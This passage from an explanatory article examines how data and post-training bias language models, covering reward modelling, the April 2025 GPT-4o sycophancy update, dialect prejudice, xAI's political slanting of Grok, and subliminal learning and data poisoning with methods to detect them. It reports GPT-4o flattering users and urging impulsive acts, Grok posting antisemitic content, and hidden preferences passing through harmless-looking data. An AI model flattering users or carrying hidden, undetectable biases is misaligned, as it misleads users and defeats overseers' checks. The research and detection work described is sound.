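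The deletions changed the text as intended, but the team did not pretrain a model on the edited text because of the cost, so the effect on a model's bias is unknown. The method may also remove accurate information. For example, it would probably delete a sentence from a news report about three white men who made racist comments while assaulting someone. A model trained without such reports might associate fewer groups with violence, but it would also know less about racist violence. A language model also judged what counts as negative, so its own biases could affect which sentences are deleted.

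Filtering can also remove data about the groups it should protect. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) reports that the filters developers use to clean web text remove a disproportionate amount of African American English, which makes up as little as 0.007% to 0.18% of the documents in major datasets. OpenAI's image filters similarly removed a disproportionate number of pictures of women.

### How ratings become a reward

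Developers often turn preference labels into a reward model, a second model that gives each answer a score. The raters see a prompt with two answers and choose one. The reward model then learns scores, r, that fit their choices:

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Next, the language model generates answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. To stop the model from changing too much, developers usually subtract a penalty, so that training maximises

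average reward − β × (divergence from the starting model)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. At the optimum, each answer's original probability has been multiplied by e^(r/β) and rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1.

This can turn a mild preference among raters into a strong tendency in the model. Suppose 60% of raters prefer an answer that agrees with the user over an equally good one that doesn't. The odds are 1.5 to 1, so the gap in reward is ln 1.5. If the starting model gives each answer half the time and β is 0.1, the odds after training are 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, and the model agrees with the user 98% of the time. Real training usually stops short of this optimum, so the shift would be smaller but in the same direction.

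Each label in this example correctly records what a rater preferred, but approval is a proxy for quality, much as spending was a proxy for illness in the hospital score. Direct preference optimisation, a newer method, skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the preference labels. It would learn the same bias towards agreement, because it uses the same labels.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

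On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. The updated model flattered people and, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, for correctness, helpfulness and safety, among other things. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers, and changed how the model used memory and newer data. In its early assessment, OpenAI said each change had looked beneficial by itself, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It added that user feedback can favour agreeable answers.

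A small change in the weights is enough to reverse which answer wins. The scores below are invented.

| | Main signal | Thumbs signal | Total with 20% weight on thumbs | Total with 40% weight on thumbs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt, correct answer | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.84 | 0.68 |
| Flattering answer | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.72 |

OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update. Its standard tests looked good, and a trial with a small number of users suggested that they liked the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for flattery and went ahead because users had responded well. The trial was poorly suited to finding the fault because users' approval had also helped to train the model, so a model that had learned to please people would naturally do well.

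Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. The rollback removed the update's bias by discarding all of its training, including any improvements. This worked because OpenAI had an earlier version that behaved better. Developers seldom have one when the bias is a stereotype learned in the first weeks of pretraining.

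A rollback doesn't repair the training method, so the same signals could produce the same result next time. In its first post about the incident, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction and to change its training to steer the model away from flattery. In a later post, it said it would add tests for flattery and let behaviour problems block a release even when user trials looked good. These changes seem right, but the posts are only weak evidence of how well the new training worked, though they are good evidence of what OpenAI did. Neither post reports measurements of flattery before the update, after it or in a retrained model, or separates the effect of the thumbs signal from the effects of the others.

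### Prejudice against a dialect

Post-training has been more successful against open racism. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) tested whether post-training had also removed prejudice that appears when nobody mentions race. They took 2,019 tweets in African American English, each with a translation into standard American English. For example, "I be so happy when I wake up" became "I am so happy when I wake up". They put each version into a prompt such as "a person who says … tends to be" and compared the probabilities the model gave to adjectives such as "intelligent" and "lazy". Unpaired tweets in the two dialects gave similar results.

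Across 12 models, writers of African American English got more negative adjectives and less prestigious jobs than other writers. In imaginary trials where the text was the only evidence, the models convicted 68.7% of defendants who used African American English and 62.1% of the others. When the defendant was guilty of murder, the models chose death over life in prison in 27.7% of cases with African American English and 22.8% of the others. These figures show that dialect alone can change a model's decision, but they don't predict real verdicts, because no court would decide a case this way. Tests with Appalachian English and with garbled text suggested that the models weren't simply marking down all non-standard writing.

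The researchers compared GPT-3, which OpenAI trained without human feedback, with GPT-3.5 to see what the feedback had changed. The table shows how favourable the models' strongest associations were, from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive).

| | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt names African Americans | 0.22 | 1.05 |
| Prompt only uses the dialect | −1.15 | −1.03 |

The first change was large and statistically significant, while the second could easily be chance. Human feedback therefore seems to have improved the model's associations with explicit mentions of Black people but left its associations with the dialect about the same. This comparison covers only one pair of models, which may also have differed in other ways.

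Hofmann and colleagues suggest that developers filter out open racism and train against it because they recognise it, whereas the usual preference datasets contain no examples that teach a model to treat the two dialects equally. The ratings may also add bias. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on pairs of answers with a known preference, then translated the prompts and answers into African American English and tested the models again. All 17 became less accurate, by 4 percentage points on average, and the drop was significant for 12. One model correctly scored a refusal above an answer that gave a number when the prompt was "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?", but scored the refusal lower when the prompt was "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

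It is less clear that reward models penalize the dialect itself. All 17 gave lower scores to the translated answers, but software had produced the translations, which may have sounded unnatural. On pairs in which people had written both versions, nine of the models scored the African American English significantly higher, and six scored the standard English significantly higher. This result is uncertain too, because Mire and colleagues had to score these texts without a prompt, whereas reward models normally score answers to prompts. Yang (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, likewise found that the dialect reward models scored higher depended on the task and the model.

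### Tests on newer models

Dialect still affects newer models. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, had Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small GPT model rate 2,019 pairs of tweets on 12 traits. Each pair was a tweet in dialect and its translation into standard English. When the models rated the two versions separately, they favoured the standard one on nearly every trait, though many of the differences were small. When they rated the two together, the gaps grew, by about half on average for DeepSeek-V3. Some of the largest gaps were for "articulate" and "incoherent". Those ratings partly describe the writing, and a tidy translation may deserve a somewhat higher score for clarity than a hasty tweet, but that wouldn't justify a gap on "lazy" or "stupid".

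The same study casts doubt on the idea that post-training has dealt with open prejudice. When the prompt named the dialects and showed both tweets, DeepSeek-V3 and the GPT model became more biased. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) also found that, in tests of decisions about people, naming the dialect usually produced more bias than writing in it, and larger models were more biased than smaller ones. Hofmann's team had named a race instead of a dialect, which may explain why their results differed, since developers have trained models to be careful about race but probably not about dialects such as Bavarian.

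Other studies measured how much dialect changes a model's answers on ordinary tasks. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested six models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Gemma 3, on judging whether posts were positive or negative. The answer changed with the dialect for 13% to 48% of posts, depending on the model. The researchers had already excluded posts whose answer changed when they translated them into standard English and back, so poor translation explains little of the inconsistency. The figures measure how often answers changed, but not which dialect the models treated worse.

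Yang found that models from four companies, including GPT-5.5, were less accurate on reasoning questions in African American English than on the same questions in standard English. One possible cause was the tokenizer, the program that splits text into pieces before the model processes it, because it breaks unfamiliar spellings into more pieces. When Yang made nine smaller models process every question letter by letter, the accuracy gap widened in five and narrowed in four, so how the tokenizer split the questions was not the main cause. Yang also found that the same content in two dialects pulled a pretrained model's parameters in directions that differed more than those for two unrelated documents in standard English. This suggests that a model learns the dialects partly as separate subjects, and that what it learns from one carries over poorly to the other. All of these models are older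 than the best ones on sale by late 2026.

### Whether post-training hides bias or changes behaviour

Many researchers think that post-training mostly hides bias. Evidence for this view includes the work of Yahia's and Hofmann's teams and *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (2024), in which GPT-4 showed no bias on three standard benchmarks but did on indirect tests of association. *Explicit vs. Implicit* (2025) found that larger models and more training data reduced open stereotyping, while indirect stereotyping grew. Post-training suppressed the open kind but had little effect on the indirect kind.

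Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Aligned but Blind* that post-training can make hidden bias worse. They compared Llama 3 70B before and after post-training. In explicit prompts, they asked whether the model agreed that, for example, "black" is related to "revolver". In implicit prompts, they asked it to match "black" and "white" with words such as "wallet" and "revolver". An unbiased model should choose each pairing about half the time.

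| Prompt | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 49.6% | 8.1% |
| Implicit | 64.1% | 91.4% |

The figures are the share of biased answers about "black". The researchers found that the post-trained model tended to treat "black" and "white" in the implicit prompts as colours. They think it therefore did not treat the prompts as questions about race, so its training against racism did not affect its answers.

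But the 91.4% may not measure racial bias if the model interpreted the words as colours. Revolvers often are black, and many English phrases link the colour with bad things. When the researchers stated in the prompt that it was about colour, the score was almost the same, at 93.6%. When they made race clear by using names such as DeShawn and Jake instead, the post-trained model gave the biased answer only 38.5% of the time. The experiment is better evidence that post-training works when a model recognises the subject than that post-training increases racism.

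That supports the other position, that post-training changes behaviour enough to matter. People are affected by what a model writes or decides, not by which of two ready-made sentences it assigns a higher probability. A fall from 49.6% to 8.1% in open agreement with racist statements is an improvement for anyone who talks to the model. The GPT-4o update also shows how much a single round of post-training can change a model's answers, though in that case for the worse. Some indirect bias can also be reduced after pretraining. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that it falls in some cases when a model reasons before it answers.

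The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because they rely on different tests. Post-training appears to change behaviour in the situations its examples cover and to leave much other behaviour unchanged. The examples cover chatbot answers to questions about race, but not the scoring of job applicants' messages that never mention race, where an applicant's dialect can still lower the score.

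If so, adding examples in the dialect should help, and Kondapally and colleagues tried it. They took the scores that Llama 3.1 8B had given to the standard tweets, used them as labels for both versions of each tweet, and retrained the model. When it rated tweets one at a time, the average gap shrank for half of the 12 traits. The improvement was less consistent when it rated both versions together, which is closer to how an employer would use a model to rank applicants. Instructing the model to be fair also reduced the bias in most cases, but the results varied with the wording of the instruction and between runs.

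## Grok and other models trained on deliberately slanted data

Developers can also change a model's politics deliberately by choosing the ratings and text they train it on. The best-documented case is Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X. Musk describes the change as a correction because he thinks other chatbots have absorbed left-wing views.

### What xAI told its annotators

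In February 2025, Business Insider reported on xAI's training methods, using internal documents and interviews with seven current and former employees. xAI required new annotators, whom it calls tutors, to read a document with instructions to look out for "woke ideology" and "cancel culture" in Grok's answers. The document listed ten principles for rating answers, including "be unbiased" and "do not moralize, preach, or judge". Grok was supposed to avoid some subjects, such as racism, Islamophobia and antisemitism, unless a user raised them.

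The document also rated some sample answers:

| Question | Grok's answer | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Is it possible to be racist against white people? | Yes, but racism is often systemic, and its effects may differ for marginalised groups | Violation: the answer should have been "a hard yes" |
| What is the government doing about the border crisis? | A list of government measures | Violation: it left out the government's critics |
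| How do you define a black person, and what about the "one-drop rule"? | A definition by ancestry and appearance, and a criticism of the rule as simplistic and discriminatory | Good: factual, with historical context |

The two ratings apply neutrality in opposite ways, since one answer lost marks for leaving out a viewpoint and the other for including one. An annotator who followed both examples would probably push Grok to the right on both subjects. xAI could reasonably defend the second rating on its own by replying that the user asked only whether such racism was possible, and that the rest of the answer presented a disputed theory as fact.

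Four workers thought the methods strongly favoured right-wing beliefs, and one described the product as "the MAGA version of ChatGPT". Another, who had worked elsewhere in the industry, called it "very normal work". xAI did not respond to the reporters.

A shared instruction can bias labels more reliably than annotators' own opinions do, because some personal differences cancel out while a common rule pushes all the labels the same way. The resulting bias is also hard to detect from the labels alone, since there may be no unbiased ones to compare them with.

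### Whether other chatbots lean left

*Musk, xAI tout newest Grok update as only 'non-woke' platform* (Miller, 2026) quotes an xAI spokesperson who called Grok 4.20 "the only non-woke AI in existence". Musk's evidence included a screenshot of chatbots' answers to whether America is on stolen land. ChatGPT and Claude answered that it is, Gemini called the question complex, and Grok answered "No". A few screenshots chosen by the company prove little, and a flat "yes" and a flat "no" to that question are equally political positions.

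There is better evidence for xAI's complaint. *AI's Political Architecture*, an essay by one of the researchers behind a large survey of Americans, reports that even Democrats saw a left-wing slant in almost all the major models released by late summer 2025. However, respondents rated Grok the most left-wing. A survey like this measures how answers come across, not whether they are wrong, and an accurate answer will look slanted if the evidence favours one party's position.

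*PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) put eight models through 20 role-play scenarios and had three judge models score the results from −100 (most conservative) to 100 (most liberal). Seven models scored between 24.8 and 38.6. Grok scored −7.8, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero. The judges gave a deliberately balanced answer an average of 15.5, so zero was not neutral on this scale. Measured from 15.5, the seven models leaned left by about 9 to 23 points, and Grok leaned right by about 23. This adjustment is rough because it depends on one sample answer.

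OpenAI told Miller that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses show any detectable political bias. If that figure covers all of ChatGPT's traffic, it is a poor measure of bias in political answers, because most conversations aren't about politics. If one response in 1,000 concerned a disputed political question, nearly a tenth of those responses could be biased and the overall rate would still be below 0.01%.

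In December 2026, Vice President JD Vance accused AI developers of pushing their politics on users. Molloy (2026) objects in *The Right's "Liberal Bias" Con Is Alive and Well* that Vance overlooked Musk, the one developer "who's been caught doing it".

### Musk's plan to rewrite the training text

Ratings affect only the later stage of training. In June 2025, Musk proposed changing the text used in pretraining as well. According to Axios' *Elon Musk wants to put his thumb on the AI scale*, he wrote that xAI would use its next model to "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge, adding missing information and deleting errors", then retrain on the result. He argued that models trained on uncorrected data contain "far too much garbage".

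The announcement is evidence of what Musk intended, but it doesn't show what xAI did. The plan also relied on Grok to identify errors, which is a weakness because Musk was unhappy with Grok's answers on the subjects he wanted corrected. xAI would therefore have had to specify which claims to change, and the rewritten text would reflect those instructions as well as any errors Grok already made.

To gather training data, Musk also asked X users for "divisive facts," meaning claims that were politically incorrect but true. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, found many falsehoods among the replies, including claims that second-hand smoke isn't real and that COVID-19 vaccines killed millions of people.

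The nearest public example of a rewritten corpus is Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by xAI's model. The company launched it in October 2025 as a less biased alternative to Wikipedia. *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (Koch and Posztos, 2026) compares the two sites' biographies of American politicians, using a classifier to estimate whether each sentence's writer supported conservatives or liberals. In February 2026, 89% of Republicans' biographies scored further to the right on Grokipedia than on Wikipedia, as did 53% of Democrats'. The average shift for Democrats was close to zero. The November results were almost the same.

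Among politicians with a voting record in Congress, articles about the most conservative read further right on Grokipedia than on Wikipedia, and articles about the most liberal read further left, possibly because the model writes about each politician as their supporters would. The classifier can't distinguish taking sides from describing a politician's views in more detail, but some of the difference looks like slant. For example, Wikipedia just reports that Ohio's governor signed an abortion law, while Grokipedia begins by calling him "a longstanding pro-life advocate". A model trained on such text might learn to exaggerate the differences between the parties instead of moving to the right on every issue.

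*Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (Vlahos, Bied and De Bie, 2026) used four language models to compare 1,394 pairs of articles about members of government. All four, including Grok, rated Grokipedia less neutral. In their judgement, Grokipedia favoured economically right-wing politicians, while Wikipedia favoured socially liberal ones. The Wikipedia result gives some support to Musk's criticism of it, but the study does not support Grokipedia as a more neutral replacement.

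### Standing instructions and training

Many of Grok's best-known political changes in 2025 required no retraining. xAI instead changed the system prompt, Grok's standing instructions. Czopek describes three cases:

| Date | Instruction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Ignore sources that say Musk or Donald Trump spreads misinformation | Users noticed, and xAI reversed the change |
| May 2025 | Give a particular response on a political topic | Grok mentioned "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about baseball and taxes |
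| July 2025 | Assume that viewpoints from the media are biased, and do "not shy away" from politically incorrect claims | Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic comments, and xAI took it offline for a time |

xAI blamed an employee for the change in February and an "unauthorized modification" for the one in May, after which it began publishing Grok's instructions. Musk said that in July Grok had been too eager to please users. That may be part of the explanation, since some users were provoking it, but the posts also followed closely after the new instruction.

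The New York Times measured the effect of such changes with 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers to the political right* explains that the reporters put xAI's old instructions back into Grok through its API, the interface for software developers. By 11 July 2025, xAI's updates had moved the answers to the right on more than half of the questions, particularly those about the government or the economy. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, according to a Times passage that FlowingData quotes.

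Some changes to Grok closely followed Musk's complaints. When Grok's answer for the greatest threat to Western civilisation was "misinformation and disinformation", Musk said he would "fix that by morning". WUSF (2025), a public radio station, reports that the new answer was "low fertility rates", a concern of Musk's. heise's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk's recent "corrections"* reports that Grok's answers moved sharply to the left just after the antisemitic posts, and that xAI reversed this shift within days.

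xAI sold businesses a version of Grok without the instructions, and it answered the same questions much more neutrally, similarly to ChatGPT and Gemini. This is the clearest evidence that the instructions caused much of the slant. It also suggests that the annotators' ratings had not moved the underlying model far from its competitors by July 2025, although the model might have been further left without those ratings. The comparisons over time are harder to interpret because xAI replaced Grok 3 with Grok 4 on 9 July. If the reporters did not run every set of instructions on the same model, some of the change could have come from training.

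Developers can easily change a model's instructions or reverse those changes. Instructions can also conflict with what a developer seems to want. *Don't Change My View* (2025) reproduces Grok 4's instructions, which let it ignore a user's demand for a partisan answer to a subjective political question and give a "non-partisan viewpoint" instead. A slant from training is harder for outsiders to identify, because it isn't written in an instruction they can read or remove.

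### Later versions of Grok

In June 2026, the Washington Post tested several companies' models for Schaul's *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (2026). The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that Grok 4.3 gave more right-leaning answers than any other model tested, but still presented only a left-leaning view more often than only a right-leaning one. Arya, which the right-wing platform Gab says it built on "conservative principles", gave a left-leaning argument 12 times as often as a right-leaning one. A developer's stated politics are therefore a poor guide to a model's answers. The Decoder suggests that Grok learned from the same data as its competitors, or even from their answers.

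*Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026) tested six models before Sweden's September election on realistic writing tasks, such as drafting a blog post about a policy. Grok 4.3 differed most from the others on migration, crime and gender. But all six models, including Grok, were closest to the centre-left Social Democrats. None of the differences in closeness between parties was statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons.

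Vetto, a company that tests models, ranked Grok 4.3 first for neutrality in simulated conversations of 26 to 30 messages. Grok passed 72% of single runs, compared with 57% for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.8. Four models acted as judges, and Vetto acknowledges that they may have political biases. The test focuses on whether a user can push a model towards one side rather than on which side it favours by default.

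The most one-sided result came in October 2026 from the research group Convovo. According to the Taiwanese news report *AI也有政黨傾向？* (林, 2026), Convovo asked two models whom to vote for in 479 American races. The researchers asked each question three times, naming only the race, turning on web search and demanding a single candidate.

| Answer | GPT-6.1 Sol | Grok 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Democrat | 1,082 | 86 |
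| Republican | 29 | 952 |
| Refused | 313 | 375 |
| Other | 13 | 24 |

When the models chose one of the two main parties, GPT chose Democrats in 97% of its answers and Grok chose Republicans in 92%. This supports xAI's complaint about its competitors, as well as their complaint about Grok. But the result depended heavily on the set-up. When the researchers turned search off and listed the candidates, Grok refused all three times in 441 of the 479 races, while GPT did so in 43. Both companies' ordinary chat apps also refused the original question, so few users would have seen such recommendations.

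These tests use different questions, so they can't show exactly how Grok changed between versions. They do suggest that by 2026 it was to the right of its main competitors. They also suggest that the difference no longer depended entirely on the instructions xAI used on X, because PoliticsBench and Convovo both tested the model through an API. xAI could still have applied other instructions in the API, and search results may have influenced the answers in Convovo's test.

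### Bias that passes through harmless text

A developer can sometimes keep a slant out of the training data by finding and deleting text that expresses it, such as the Grokipedia sentence about Ohio's governor. But developers increasingly train models on text that other models wrote, and such text can carry a bias without expressing it.

Alex Cloud and colleagues discovered this effect, called subliminal learning, in 2025. *You Didn't Have to Say it like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) describes the original experiment. Cloud's team instructed a model, the "teacher", to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed any output that referred to owls and used the rest to train a "student", a copy of the same model without the instruction. The student then named owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before.

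Gisler and colleagues tested whether ordinary sentences could have the same effect. They told a teacher model, OpenAI's small GPT-4.1 nano, to love a particular animal and to paraphrase 1,000 sentences faithfully. Some sentences had nothing to do with animals, and others attacked the teacher's favourite, such as one that called dolphins "vicious bullies". After another model filtered out inaccurate paraphrases, the researchers trained a student model, a copy of GPT-4.1 nano, on 10,000 of the remaining paraphrases. The table shows how many percentage points more often this student chose the animal than a student whose teacher had not been told to love it.

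| Animal | Unrelated sentences | Sentences against the animal |
|---|---|---|
| Dolphin | 19.1 | 18.1 |
| Eagle | 11.1 | 12.8 |
| Owl | 3.6 | not tested |
| Elephant | 2.6 | not tested |
| Wolf | 2.1 | not tested |

The result for owls could be chance, and only dolphins and eagles showed a large effect. For those two, sentences that contradicted the teacher's preference passed it to students about as well as unrelated sentences did. This is less surprising given that training a model to paraphrase an insult need not change its preferences. When the teacher had no preference, training on the hostile sentences did not reduce students' preference for the animals.

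A second model re-checked the paraphrases and found that very few had softened the insults. No person checked the paraphrases systematically, so small differences in meaning may remain. Still, a developer reading this data would be very unlikely to spot a fondness for dolphins in it.

### Why the bias transfers

A simplified calculation shows why it matters that the teacher and student are copies. Suppose the student's parameters are θ and the teacher's are θ + δ, where δ is a small change that causes the bias. Let J(x) describe how the model's output for prompt x changes as each parameter moves. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by about J(x)δ, and a training step that reduces the squared difference moves the student's parameters by

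η · J(x)ᵀJ(x)δ

where η sets the size of the step. The overlap between this movement and δ is η‖J(x)δ‖², which is never negative. Training on the teacher's output therefore moves the student towards the teacher, or leaves it where it is, even if the prompt has nothing to do with the bias. If the two models started with different parameters, there is no such guarantee.

The calculation does not fully explain the animal experiments, where the bias came from an instruction and not from changed parameters. Morgulis and Hewitt (2026), in *Subliminal Steering*, summarise three explanations from other researchers:

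- Linked words: a model's scores for different words are not fully independent, so raising the score for "owl" also raises the scores for some unrelated numbers. The teacher writes those numbers more often, and a student that learns to do the same becomes more likely to say "owl".
- Close choices: at some points in a text, several next words are about equally suitable, and the teacher's preference tips the balance. Over thousands of examples these small choices add up.
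- A shared direction: the instruction shifts the teacher's internal signals in a particular direction, and training on its output shifts the student's in the same direction.

Morgulis and Hewitt found evidence for the shared direction. They added a fixed signal inside a teacher model to make it favour an animal or a phrase, then had it write random numbers. In four small models, training a student on these numbers shifted its internal signals in the same direction, mostly in the same layers. The method also made students more likely to produce statements such as "AI is superior to humans", though the probability stayed low. When they instead instructed the teacher in words, as Cloud's team had done, there was meaningful transfer in only one of the four models.

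Nearly all the evidence concerns copies of the same model. Gisler and colleagues mention one experiment in which a preference passed between different models, but the text still contained associations with the preference, which a filter might catch. If Grok did learn from competitors' answers, it more likely picked up their politics from the content of those answers.

Musk's plan would be closer to the paraphrase experiment. If xAI had Grok rewrite text and then trained the same model on it, Grok's preferences could carry over even if the rewritten sentences were accurate. There would be less reason to expect this if xAI trained a new model from scratch, and the main concern would then be slant in the text itself.

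### Keeping slanted data out

Outsiders can slant a developer's data too. In data poisoning, an attacker places misleading or harmful examples where a developer is likely to collect them, so that a model trained on them misbehaves. The attacker may want the model to lean one way on everything or only on a certain subject. A slant on one subject is harder to find by testing, because the tests may not cover that subject.

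One defence is to record where each training document came from and which model, if any, wrote or edited it. Developers can then remove everything from a source that turns out to be unreliable. Gisler and colleagues also suggest testing the model that generated the data. Asking the teacher model to name its favourite animal would have exposed the bias that nobody could see in its paraphrases. But web text seldom comes with a reliable record of who or what wrote it, and testing exposes a bias only if the developer asks about the right subject. Influence functions can help trace a bias to particular examples, but only after a model has been trained on them.

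In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) try to predict how a dataset will affect a model before training on it. They run the examples through the existing model, average its internal signals, and add that average while the model answers test questions. If the model starts to favour something, training on the data may produce the same preference. They tested the method on datasets that looked harmless but came from biased teacher models. The table shows how often one model, Qwen3-14B, named each favourite.

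| Favourite | Before training | Predicted | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| United Kingdom | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

Neither keyword searches nor asking GPT-4o to inspect the data detected any of these biases. The new method predicted the right direction for three of the four, but badly underestimated the effect for Reagan and was completely wrong about New York. Training on ordinary data also made the model almost stop naming New York, so the training itself probably caused that drop. The researchers tried several strengths for the added signal and reported the best result, which makes the predictions look better than a developer could expect in practice.

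The method took roughly a fifth of the computing time of training, so it could be useful as an early warning. Its main weakness is that someone has to guess which bias to test for. Morgulis and Hewitt avoided having to guess for their own datasets. They trained a single signal on the suspect data, added it to the original model and had another model describe what the answers had in common. The descriptions often identified the hidden bias.

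Both tests were easier than checking a real training set, because every example in each biased dataset came from a biased teacher. If such examples were only a small part of a large dataset, their effect on an average would be much weaker and easier to miss.
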